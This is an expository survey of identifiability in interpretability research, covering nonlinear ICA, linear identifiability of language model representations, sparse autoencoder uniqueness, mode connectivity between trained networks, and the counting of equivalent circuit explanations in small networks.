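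A method given only the images can't distinguish these accounts, so its output must be entangled with respect to at least one of them. The theorem doesn't rule out that real data have structure a method could use. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image data sets with 50 random seeds per setting. Seeds and tuning choices mattered more than the method, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify the good models without the true labels.

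### Auxiliary variables, interventions and sparse mixing

Extra information can distinguish between accounts that fit the original data equally well. In the example of the two Gaussians, suppose that $s_1$ has variance 4 in a second batch of data while $s_2$ still has variance 1. The rotated variables now have covariance $(4-1)/2 = 1.5$, so they aren't independent in the second batch, and the rotated account fails. The batch label is an auxiliary variable, meaning something observed that changes how the hidden variables are distributed.

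The same idea works for nonlinear mixing. In the proof that Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch, the log-density of the data in batch $\tau$ is

$$\log p_\tau(x) = \sum_i \left[b_i(s_i) + \lambda_{\tau,i}\, q_i(s_i)\right] + \log|\det J(x)|,$$

where $J$ describes how the unmixing function stretches space and only the numbers $\lambda_{\tau,i}$ differ between batches. Subtracting batch 0 from batch $\tau$ removes the unknown stretching and leaves

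$$\sum_i (\lambda_{\tau,i} - \lambda_{0,i})\, q_i(s_i).$$

Any other account that fits the data must give the same sums. If there are more batches than variables and the batches vary enough, its $q_i$ must be linear combinations of the original ones. Linear ICA can then undo this mixing, but it recovers $q_i(s_i)$ rather than $s_i$ itself. For instance, if the batches differ only in variance, $q_i$ is the square, so the sign of $s_i$ is lost.

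The theorem requires the auxiliary variable to take enough different values. One version, in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, needs $2n+1$ suitable values for $n$ hidden variables, or 21 values for 10 variables. *ICE-BeeM* (2020) drops the assumption that the hidden variables are independent, but still needs an auxiliary variable. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) needs no auxiliary variable, but assumes that the mixing is sparse, so that each observation depends on only some of the hidden variables.

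Causal representation learning applies this theory to hidden variables that may influence one another, typically using data from several interventions on them. Joshi and colleagues describe a version for language models, the sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown concepts. It provably recovers the concepts that vary, up to order and scale. But it can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the pairs, so a researcher who writes the pairs partly decides which concepts the method can find.

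### What a next-token predictor's outputs determine

A language model's training data do include something like labels, namely the next tokens. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, used this to prove a positive result about the last layer. Let $f(x)$ be the final vector for a text $x$, with $M$ coordinates, and let $g(y)$ be the model's vector for the token $y$. The probability of each next token is

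$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}}.$$

Dividing the probabilities of two tokens $a$ and $b$ cancels the denominator, and taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{p(a \mid x)}{p(b \mid x)} = (g(a)-g(b))\cdot f(x).$$

If a second model $(f',g')$ assigns the same probabilities, then

$$(g'(a)-g'(b))\cdot f'(x) = (g(a)-g(b))\cdot f(x)$$

for every text and every pair of tokens. Choose $M$ pairs and make the differences the columns of two square matrices, $L$ and $L'$. The $M$ equations become $L'^\top f'(x) = L^\top f(x)$. If both matrices are invertible,

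$$f'(x) = A f(x), \qquad A = (L'^\top)^{-1}L^\top.$$

The matrix $A$ is the same for every text, so the two representations differ only by an invertible linear map. Conversely, any invertible $A$ gives an equivalent model if one replaces each $g(y)$ with $(A^{\top})^{-1}g(y)$. The proof needs at least $M+1$ tokens whose vectors differ in enough directions. GPT-2 small has about 50,000 tokens and $M = 768$.

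This leaves more freedom than the rotations of the residual stream discussed earlier, because the two models may compute $f$ in completely different ways. For example, the map

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

takes the perpendicular vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ to $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, which are 45 degrees apart. Angles, lengths, nearest neighbours and individual coordinates are therefore not determined by the model's outputs. But parallel vectors stay parallel. If the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" in one model, it is in the other too. Any concept that a linear probe (a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the coordinates) can read from $f$ is also readable from $f'$, with adjusted weights.

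How precisely a representation must be recovered depends on its use. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a linear classifier needs the representation to be recovered only up to a linear map and a shift, whereas editing a piece of knowledge requires recovering the individual variables.

Some models fail the condition on token vectors. If a direction in $f$ is perpendicular to every difference between token vectors, it has no effect on the probabilities, and an equivalent model could have any values along it. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to such models, and to pairs of models with different numbers of coordinates, by comparing only the parts that affect the output. It proves that, under suitable conditions, a linear property holds either in every model with a given next-token distribution or in none.

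These results concern only the last layer. Most claims about attention heads and neurons concern earlier layers. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) describes identifiability in those layers as an open problem.

### Models with nearly the same outputs

Two separately trained models never have exactly the same outputs, so the theorem is useful only if close outputs imply similar representations. Nielsen and colleagues showed in the same paper that models with close outputs can have dissimilar representations. They measured closeness by KL divergence, an average log-ratio of probabilities that is zero when two distributions match.

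Their counterexample gives each label a vector of length $\rho$ in its own direction and places each input's representation nearest to the correct label. A second model shuffles the labels' directions and moves the input representations to match. As $\rho$ grows, both models assign almost all the probability to the same correct label, so the KL divergence between them approaches zero. It fell from 0.89 at $\rho = 3$ to 0.0001 at $\rho = 18$. A standard measure of linear similarity, which is 1 when one representation is a linear map of the other, stayed near 0.001 throughout. The shuffle changes the relative probabilities of the wrong labels, but these probabilities are so small that the changes barely affect the KL divergence.

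A similar shuffle appeared in image classifiers with two-dimensional representations. The cluster for trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one training run, and between automobiles and horses in another. The two models had nearly equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, and a linear similarity of 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the construction, because the divergence between the models was about 1.1, so their outputs weren't close. In experiments on synthetic data, wider networks had more similar representations.

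Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, proved that a different measure does give a guarantee. Logit distance is the root mean squared difference between two models' logits, and it counts unlikely tokens as much as likely ones. If it is small enough, the last-layer representations must be nearly linear maps of each other. KL divergence also gives a bound if every token has probability at least $\tau$:

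$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\, d_{\text{KL}}.$$

With 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the factor in front of $d_{\text{KL}}$ is at least 23 million. A divergence of 0.001 would then guarantee only that the squared distance is below about 23,000.

The difference also appeared in "student" networks trained to imitate a teacher that classified pictures of birds. A linear probe could read an attribute such as crest colour from the teacher's representation. Students trained on KL divergence classified the birds more accurately than students trained on logits, but probes on the KL-trained students' representations read the attribute at little better than chance. For one version of the logit training, probe accuracy was 17 percentage points below the teacher's. So a concept found in one model may not be linearly readable in another that behaves much like it.

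### When a sparse code is unique

To go beyond a linear map and single out individual features, interpretability researchers usually rely on sparsity. They assume that an activation vector $h$ is a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary,

$$h = Dz,$$

where the columns of $D$ are the feature directions and the code $z$ has at most $k$ nonzero entries. A sparse autoencoder is a model trained to find such a dictionary and the code for each activation.

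Even with a known dictionary, the code may not be unique. Take the features $d_1 = (1,0)$, $d_2 = (0,1)$ and $d_3 = (1,1)$. The vector $(2,1)$ equals both $2d_1 + d_2$ and $d_1 + d_3$. Both codes use two features with positive weights.

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent, which is 3 in this example. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) explains that a code with fewer than spark/2 nonzero entries is the unique sparsest code for the vector it produces. If two different codes this sparse produced the same vector, their difference would give a linear dependence among fewer columns than the spark, which is impossible. In the example, codes with one feature are therefore unique, but codes with two may not be.

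Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) point out in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* that almost every dictionary with at least $2k$ rows passes this test for codes with $k$ features. But checking a particular dictionary is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. Spark also does not account for noise. Two nearly parallel features are linearly independent, but a tiny measurement error can make one look like the other.

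Noise-resistant guarantees therefore require the features to be close to perpendicular. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) studied Pythia-160M, a small language model, using 4,096 features in 768 dimensions, with 40 active at a time. At that size, the classical guarantee of unique codes requires the coherence, which is the largest absolute cosine between any two features, to be below $1/79$, or about 0.013. This is impossible because any 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions include a pair with an absolute cosine of at least 0.033. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the codes could still be unique, but this theorem can't establish it.

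### When the dictionary is unique

In practice the dictionary is unknown too. Garfinkle and Hillar prove that, under conditions on the dictionary and the data, sparse data determine the dictionary up to the order and scale of its features, with an error proportional to the noise. In the simplest version, the dictionary must satisfy the spark condition, and the learned one must have no more features than the original. The features must also be active in varied enough combinations that those containing any given feature have no other feature in common.

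Language may well break the last requirement. Suppose that a feature for Paris, $P$, is active only when a feature for cities, $C$, is active as well. Then

$$aP + bC = a(P+C) + (b-a)C,$$

so a dictionary containing $P+C$ in place of $P$ fits just as well. When $a = b$ it needs one active feature instead of two, and a preference for sparsity actually favours the merged feature.

In general, the theorem also requires $m(k-1)\binom{m}{k} + m$ samples for $m$ features with $k$ active, which is more than $10^{100}$ for 4,096 features with 40 active. Nelson and colleagues trained on 512 million tokens. Far fewer samples may be enough, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

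### Whether language models meet the conditions

No one is known to have verified these conditions for a language model's activations, and there are reasons to doubt that they hold. Barez and colleagues think high coherence is probably unavoidable because the features of language are correlated.

Nelson and colleagues use a weaker condition, which requires features to be nearly perpendicular only if they are active in the same input or in a pair of inputs. They prove that separately trained sparse autoencoders must nearly agree on both the dictionary and the codes if this condition holds, the combinations of active features are varied enough, and the reconstruction error is low. They also prove that agreement on the dictionary doesn't guarantee agreement on the codes, because for some dictionaries two equally accurate encoders can activate different features on the same input.

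When Nelson and colleagues trained one of their modified autoencoders twice on synthetic data, the overlap between the two runs' active features was 0.997 out of 1. On Pythia-160M, the same design reached only 0.375. Its reconstruction error was also higher, at 0.148 compared with 0.001 on the synthetic data, so the theorem's guarantee was much weaker there. Nelson and colleagues attribute the lower overlap to the difficulty of training. Another possible reason is that the synthetic data were sparse sums of 4,096 directions, while Pythia's activations may not have that structure.

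Researchers can also change the language model to fit the theory. Barez and colleagues describe work that retrains a model together with its sparse autoencoder while pushing the feature directions to be perpendicular. The retrained model's features are easier to identify, but the original model may have represented the same information differently.

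## Experiments on paths between trained networks

Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights often perform equally well but have very different final weights. To see how such networks are related, researchers gradually change one network's weights into the other's and measure the loss along the way. The networks are mode connected if some path between them keeps the loss low. Several groups have used these paths to judge whether two networks rely on the same mechanism.

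### Measuring a loss barrier

The simplest path is a straight line, on which the network at position $\lambda$ has weights $(1-\lambda)\theta_A + \lambda\theta_B$. The loss barrier is the most by which its loss exceeds the corresponding mixture of the endpoint losses:

$$B = \max_{0 \le \lambda \le 1}\left[L\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A + \lambda\theta_B\big) - (1-\lambda)L(\theta_A) - \lambda L(\theta_B)\right].$$

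Experimenters estimate the peak loss on a path between two trained networks from a limited number of points. The peak is usually halfway along, according to *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024).

Swapping the two neurons in the earlier network $y = 3\max(0,2x) + 5\max(0,1-x)$ gives a copy that computes the same function. Halfway between the original and the copy, both neurons have incoming weight 0.5, bias 0.5 and outgoing weight 4, so the network computes $8\max(0,\,0.5x+0.5)$. It outputs 4 instead of 5 at $x=0$, and 8 instead of 6 at $x=1$. If the original outputs at these two inputs are the targets, the barrier is $(1+4)/2 = 2.5$.

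### Curved paths

In 2018, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (*Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*) and, independently, Draxler and colleagues reported that curved or bent paths of nearly constant loss connect trained networks even when the straight line between them crosses a high loss barrier. A bent path has two straight segments that join the networks through a third set of weights, $\theta_C$, which is trained to lower the loss at points along both segments.

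Spare neurons help explain why such paths exist. Suppose the swapped networks have a third neuron with outgoing weight zero. Its incoming weights can change to match the first neuron's. The outgoing weight of 3 can then move gradually from the first neuron to its duplicate, which makes the first neuron the spare one. Repeating these moves completes the swap without changing any output.

Some of the early evidence may be weaker than it looked. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025), which proposes a competing method, notes that the two ResNet-50 image classifiers in one of Garipov and colleagues' experiments came from the same pretrained model. But later work connected networks with separate starting weights. For example, *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) reports a path between two networks for addition modulo 97, along which the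 training loss stayed below 0.0015. *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (Benton, Maddox and colleagues, 2021) found that multi-dimensional regions of low loss connect independently trained networks.

### Straight paths and shared training

Straight low-loss paths appear when networks share their early training. Frankle and colleagues showed this in 2020 by copying a partly trained network and continuing to train the copies with different data orders. The straight path between two copies could cross a barrier of higher loss if they split very early, but not if they split later. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the design on ResNet-20, a small image classifier, and notes that the split can come early relative to the full length of training without creating a barrier.

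Fine-tuned language models share all of their pretraining, and *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as the most important reason that straight paths connect them so well. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) reports barriers below 0.35 even between heavily overfitted models. These models were fine-tuned with LoRA, which permits only low-rank changes to the weights.

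### Reordering neurons

In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that even separately trained networks have a straight low-loss path between them once their neurons are reordered to match. In the example above, undoing the swap reduces the barrier from 2.5 to zero.

A layer's neurons can be ordered in far too many ways to try them all. In 2022, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa published Git Re-Basin, a set of methods for finding a good ordering. Its weight-matching method pairs neurons across the two networks that have similar incoming and outgoing weights. The best ordering of one layer depends on the ordering of the layers next to it, so the algorithm solves one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, and repeats. Another method pairs neurons with similar activations.

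Git Re-Basin removed the barrier between separately trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Those networks used LayerNorm, but Jordan and colleagues soon extended the result to other kinds of normalisation. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) notes that Git Re-Basin also required networks 32 times the usual width. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) reports that barriers between ResNet-20 networks are still large after reordering at the standard width and at twice that width.

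### Transformers and wider symmetries

Transformers have other symmetries besides reordering. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* also rotates the residual stream, choosing the rotation by gradient descent on the loss of networks between the endpoints. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) adds the symmetries inside attention heads and transforms both networks instead of one.

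| Separately trained pair | No alignment | Reordering only | Wider symmetries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 1.69 | 0.45 | 0.00 | *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* |
| Small GPT-2 models | 4.35 | 1.58 | 0.41 | *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* |
| Large vision transformers, ImageNet | 6.47 | – | 0.66 | Li and Shen |
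| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | – | 0.18 | Li and Shen |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | – | 0.23 | Li and Shen |

Li and Shen call the barrier of 0.18 near zero. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so this barrier means the worst network on the path has about 20% higher perplexity than a typical endpoint. Without alignment, the barrier of 6.28 would multiply perplexity by more than 500. The barrier stayed low for Pythia models up to 6.9 billion parameters but was significantly higher for OLMo-7B, another open language model. Li and Shen suggest that training data, initialisation or optimisation could explain the difference.

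Adding a single bend to the path between two networks removes most of the barrier that remains after alignment. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) aligned pairs of small GPT-2 models trained on five text datasets. Barriers on the straight paths averaged between 0.18 and 0.45, depending on the dataset and optimiser, and fell to between 0.01 and 0.06 with one trainable bend.

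### Mechanistic Mode Connectivity

None of these measurements shows how the networks reach their answers. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2023), Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues studied this by training networks to rely on different information. They added a shortcut to CIFAR-10 images, a box of 3 by 3 pixels whose position indicated the correct class. Networks trained with the box learned to rely on it, while those trained without it had to use the picture itself. In CIFAR-100, the box's colour gave the first digit of the class number and its position gave the second. A third dataset joined each photograph to a picture of clothing that also indicated the class.

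They defined a mechanism by the changes to the data that a network can ignore. Suppose that independent hidden variables, such as the box's position and the object's shape, generate each image. A network is invariant to variable $i$ if resetting that variable at random doesn't increase its loss:

$$L(f(D;\theta)) = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\, L\big(f(D_{i \to \alpha};\theta)\big),$$

where $D_{i\to\alpha}$ is the dataset with variable $i$ set to $\alpha$ and the original labels kept. Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same variables. To test this, the researchers removed the box, moved it at random, or replaced the photograph while keeping the box.

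A straight line between a box-reliant network and a picture-reliant one crossed a barrier, even after reordering neurons. Curved paths of the form

$$(1-t)^2\theta_1 + 2t(1-t)\theta_{12} + t^2\theta_2,$$

with a trained middle point $\theta_{12}$, connected the same networks without a barrier. But performance on the altered images changed along those paths, so the networks on them did not all rely on the same information.

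In a second test, Lubana and colleagues trained networks on images with boxes and then fine-tuned them on images without boxes. With a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned network usually remained connected to the original by a straight path and still relied on the box. A large learning rate produced both a barrier on that path and different responses to the altered images. If the box had predicted the class perfectly during the first stage, even a small learning rate had both effects, because the original network had learned nothing useful about the rest of the image.

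In one comparison, 60% of the original training images had boxes, and fine-tuning used 2,500 images without them. The fine-tuned network's accuracy was 98.4% with the box in the right place and 23.6% with it in a random place. When the researchers replaced the photograph but kept the box, the network still chose the class indicated by the box 83.4% of the time. They then tried a fine-tuning method that raises the loss on the straight line back to the original network. Accuracy with a randomly placed box rose to 73.4%, and the network chose the box's class over the photograph's only 8.75% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The method also pushes the network's average representation of each class to be the same with and without boxes, so the improvement can't be attributed to the loss barrier alone.

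Based on these results, Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if no straight low-loss path connects two networks, even after accounting for symmetries, then the networks are mechanistically dissimilar. They prove this only for a model with one hidden layer on simplified data.

### Text classifiers that generalise differently

The image experiments used shortcuts that the researchers had planted. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found a similar split in ordinary training. They studied 100 copies of BERT, a 2018 Google language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training data and the starting weights of the final classifier.

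Juneja and colleagues measured the largest barrier on any stretch of the straight line between each pair of models, and used these barriers to group the models. Twelve models formed a separate, smaller cluster. On ordinary test sentences, average accuracy was 83.9% in this cluster and 84.4% in the larger one. On sentence pairs that share words but differ in meaning, such as "The dog scared the cat" and "The dog was scared by the cat", the smaller cluster averaged 9.6% and the larger one 30.1%. The smaller cluster seemed to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words, while the larger one was more sensitive to syntax, though it still failed most of these tests.

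Curved paths of nearly constant ordinary loss again connected the clusters, but the loss on the difficult pairs rose along them. Juneja and colleagues used Git Re-Basin's methods to look for a reordering of neurons within attention heads that would improve the match. They found none, so neuron order probably doesn't explain the barriers. They did not test the wider symmetries that later work used.

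### Whether a path implies a shared mechanism

A curved path doesn't imply a shared mechanism, since both groups found such paths between networks that generalise differently. A straight path is better evidence, but it isn't proof. For example, in a model $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, $x_1$ could describe an object's shape and $x_2$ its background, with both always equal to the correct output in the training data. The weights $(1,0)$ use only shape and $(0,1)$ only background, but every mixture $(1-\lambda,\lambda)$ on the straight path between them also fits these data perfectly, so the barrier is zero. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge this kind of exception, and Barez and colleagues warn that the absence of a barrier doesn't guarantee the same mechanism.

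Low loss along a path doesn't even guarantee that the network's function stays the same. *Flat oceans* (2026) therefore separately measures how far the outputs on a straight path differ from those of the endpoints. The structure of the weights can also change. Zhang and colleagues connected a GPT-2 model trained with the AdamW optimiser to one trained with Muon, a newer optimiser. Along the path, the loss stayed between 3.48 and 3.55, while a measure of how evenly one weight matrix spreads its effect across directions rose from 61 to 140. They did not test whether the model's mechanisms also changed.

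### Whether a barrier implies different mechanisms

A low-loss path proves that two networks are connected, but a barrier may mean only that the search missed a suitable alignment. Aligning the small GPT-2 models with a wider set of symmetries removed most of the barrier that remained after reordering. Large barriers remained between the standard-width ResNet-20 networks that Kiss and colleagues trained, even though the networks differed only in random seed. A failed alignment could also explain those barriers, so they don't by themselves show that the networks use different mechanisms.

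The list of symmetries may also be incomplete. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) studies networks in which fixed weights prevent an exact swap of neurons. Two neurons may still be able to exchange roles on the inputs that actually occur. For example, a neuron that receives no input from one pixel may recover that pixel's value from correlated pixels. Separate training runs can then assign the same features to different neurons, even though no exact symmetry of the architecture connects the resulting networks.

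Juneja and colleagues also found barriers of similar size among fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa, BERT's successor, but no clear clusters. This is another reason for caution, because the barriers did not divide these models into groups with distinct strategies.

Lubana and colleagues' definition also covers only how a network's performance responds to changes in its input. It can't distinguish two internal algorithms for the same function. On inputs of 0 and 1, two ReLU neurons can compute exclusive-or as

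$$\max(0,\,x_1+x_2) - 2\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-1)$$

or as

$$\max(0,\,x_1-x_2) + \max(0,\,x_2-x_1).$$

These two networks use the earlier algorithms "at least one, and not both" and "one without the other". Their outputs agree on all four inputs, so they count as mechanistically similar on those inputs. But every path between them, straight or curved, crosses a barrier. Some outgoing weight has to go from negative to positive, however the neurons are ordered or rescaled. When that weight reaches zero, only one neuron still affects the output, and a single ReLU neuron can't bring the mean squared error below 0.25. The conjecture, taken literally, is therefore false for networks this narrow. Zhang and colleagues prove that a similar barrier can separate AdamW and Muon solutions in another two-neuron network.

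With four neurons, the barrier can disappear. If the first two neurons have the incoming weights and biases from the first formula, and the other two have those from the second, then the network runs the first algorithm with outgoing weights of $(1,-2,0,0)$ and the second with $(0,0,1,1)$. Every point on the straight line between these settings computes exclusive-or exactly, although the endpoints use the same two algorithms as before.

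## Counting every explanation of a small network

When a network is small enough, researchers can test every candidate explanation and count the ones that fit. Neuroscientists made a similar count first. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated the pyloric circuit, a group of neurons that produces a repeating three-part rhythm in a lobster's stomach. Their simplified model had three neurons and seven synapses. They tried five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse, which gave 20,250,000 circuits. In 4,047,375 of these (20%), the neurons fired in the right order. In 452,516 (2.2% of the total), all 15 measures of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, also fell within the normal range from recordings of 99 lobsters.

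The circuits with a normal rhythm included all 150 combinations of neuron versions, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. The other synapse was weak in 99.9% of these circuits. A normal rhythm therefore tightly constrains only one of these parameters. The simulations show which circuits could produce the rhythm, not whether real lobsters vary this much. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues critically examined that conclusion using their own experiments and models.

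Prinz and colleagues counted different circuits with the same behaviour. Méloux and colleagues instead took one trained network at a time, with all its weights known, and counted the explanations of that network.

### Two ways to compute XOR

Their main example was a network trained to compute exclusive-or. Writing $\lor$ for "or", $\land$ for "and" and $\lnot$ for "not", two ways to build this function from simpler logic gates are

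$$(A \lor B) \land \lnot(A \land B) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (A \land \lnot B) \lor (B \land \lnot A).$$

These are the same two algorithms as before, "not both" on the left and "one side only" on the right.

| $A, B$ | At least one | Both | Only $A$ | Only $B$ | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

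The two algorithms respond differently when an experimenter overwrites an intermediate value. Suppose the input is (1,1) and the experimenter replaces one intermediate value with its value on (0,0). In the "not both" algorithm, changing "both" from 1 to 0 changes the output from 0 to 1. In the "one side only" algorithm, the intermediate values are the same on (0,0) and (1,1), so the replacement has no effect.

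Experiments of this kind can settle the matter in some networks. Take the earlier ReLU network

$$y = \max(0,\,x_1+x_2) - 2\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-1),$$

and count any output above 0.5 as a 1. If the first neuron stands for "at least one" and the second for "both", then the "not both" algorithm correctly predicts the result of every swap. The "one side only" algorithm can't, wherever one places its intermediate values. It treats (0,1) and (1,0) differently, but both neurons have the same activations on those two inputs.

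### Circuit first or algorithm first

Méloux and colleagues divided interpretability methods into two strategies. In the one they call "where-then-what", a researcher finds a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then works out what its parts compute. In "what-then-where", the researcher starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that carry its intermediate values. They used four criteria to decide which explanations were valid:

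- A circuit, run without the rest of the network, must give the right output for every input.
- An interpretation of a circuit must assign logic gates that are consistent with its neurons' activations.
- A mapping from an algorithm to neurons must have perfect interchange intervention accuracy, so the algorithm must correctly predict the output after every swap of activations.
- The mapping must be minimal, with no unnecessary neurons. Otherwise one could add a neuron that has no effect and count the result as a new explanation.

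In one XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 combinations of circuit and interpretation. Starting from the algorithm gave fewer explanations, but they still found 159 perfect minimal mappings with only two candidate algorithms.

The number of explanations grew rapidly with the width of the network. Between the narrowest and widest networks, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. The counts fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on more logic functions at once, up to four. Similarly, Prinz and colleagues had suggested that requiring the simulated lobster circuits to produce different rhythms under different chemical signals, as the real circuit does, might rule out many of them.

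*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a 2026 follow-up, looked for the conditions that produce equivalent circuits by training small networks on logic functions with different architectures and training methods. Wider hidden layers again led to many more equivalent circuits. Task complexity was also a strong predictor, with simpler tasks leading to more redundancy. One plausible reason is that a wide network with an easy task has many more parts than it needs.

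### How many of the explanations conflict

The counts include explanations that hardly differ. Suppose the earlier network had $n$ copying neurons instead of two. Every nonempty subset of these neurons is then a perfect circuit, so there are $2^n - 1$ perfect circuits. With 10 neurons there are 1,023, but only 10 are minimal, and the statement "any one of these neurons is enough" describes all 1,023. The number of circuits can therefore grow exponentially with the width while the number of minimal circuits grows linearly.

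Something like this may have happened in the 2026 follow-up. As tasks became simpler, the number of redundant circuits increased, but the networks collapsed to one causal pathway. A researcher who counted only circuits would miss this and conclude that the mechanism was becoming less certain.

Some interpretations differ only in wording. In the two-neuron ReLU network, the first neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, and 1 or 2 otherwise. One can read a high activation as "at least one input is 1" or a low activation as "neither input is 1". The second neuron also has two such readings, so there are four ways to label the pair, and all four describe the same computation. If an enumeration counts each labelling separately, the total can double with every neuron. Readers can't tell from an average of 535.8 interpretations how many differ only in wording.

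The number of mappings can also overstate how much they disagree. If a neuron in the first layer calculates "both" and passes the value to a neuron in the second layer, swapping activations at either neuron can have the predicted effect. The two mappings are incompatible under the definition used by Méloux and colleagues because they put the value in different places, but they could equally describe two points on the same path.

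The problem remains even though these objections reduce the counts. The 159 mappings already exclude unnecessary neurons, and since they are split between two candidate algorithms, at least one must have 80 or more placements. Even if many of these placements lie along shared paths, it would be false to claim that a particular group of neurons is the only place where the network carries out a step of that algorithm.

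A more systematic approach is to ask when two algorithms count as the same. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test the idea, Sun and Toneva wrote six transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list and two used counting to find duplicates. They then generated 100 variants of each transformer and used the networks' representations to measure how hard the six groups were to tell apart, on a scale where 1 means indistinguishable. The sorting algorithms had an average similarity of 0.43 with each other and 0.01 with the counting algorithms. Two explanations can therefore differ a little or a lot, but a plain count weights these differences equally.

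### Whether the smallest circuit is the right one

If we keep only the simplest explanation, which algorithms remain depends on which gates are allowed. If "$A$ and not $B$" counts as a single gate, both of the XOR algorithms above need three gates. If every "not" counts separately, the "not both" algorithm needs four and the "one side only" algorithm needs five. Our choice of the one with fewer gates would then depend on the notation rather than on anything in the network.

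For circuits, even "smallest" has several meanings. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate four of them with a network that has six parts:

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0.$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means exclusive-or. The output combines all six parts with exclusive-or, and because equal values cancel, it is always $x_2$.

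The weakest standard, quasi-minimality, requires at least one part of the circuit to be essential. The complete network passes, since removing $v_1$ changes the output. Local minimality requires every part to be individually essential. The circuit $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ passes this test, even though one could remove $v_2$ and $v_3$ together. Subset-minimality rules that out by requiring that no group of parts can be removed. Both $\{v_2, v_4\}$ and $\{v_1\}$ pass. A cardinally minimal circuit has the fewest parts of any faithful circuit, and here only $\{v_1\}$ qualifies.

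Of the 64 subsets of this network, 16 reproduce its output. Five of these are subset-minimal: $\{v_1\}$ and the four pairs that combine $v_2$ or $v_3$ with $v_4$ or $v_5$. Only the strictest standard leaves a single explanation, and it wouldn't in the earlier network with two identical copying neurons.

Common search methods don't meet that standard. A simple greedy search removes one part at a time and puts it back if the output changes. If it goes through the parts in order from $v_1$, it removes only $v_6$ and ends with five parts, although one would have been enough. It misses a one-part circuit because adding a part to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful. For example, $\{v_1\}$ is faithful, $\{v_1, v_2\}$ isn't, and $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ is again.

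In the 2026 follow-up, training methods that encourage sparsity correlated only weakly with uniqueness, even though they leave the network with fewer spare parts from the start. One of these methods was L1 regularisation, which penalises the absolute size of the weights and so pushes many of them to zero.

### What running a circuit alone assumes

Even a unique smallest circuit might not be the one the network uses. Consider a network whose input $x$ is 0 or 1:

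$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x - h_1), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

In normal operation, $h_1$ carries the input to the output and $h_2$ is always 0. But if an experimenter deletes $h_1$ by setting it to 0, $h_2$ becomes $x$ and the output is still correct. So $\{h_1\}$ and $\{h_2\}$ are each perfect circuits when run alone, even though $h_2$ is never active in the intact network.

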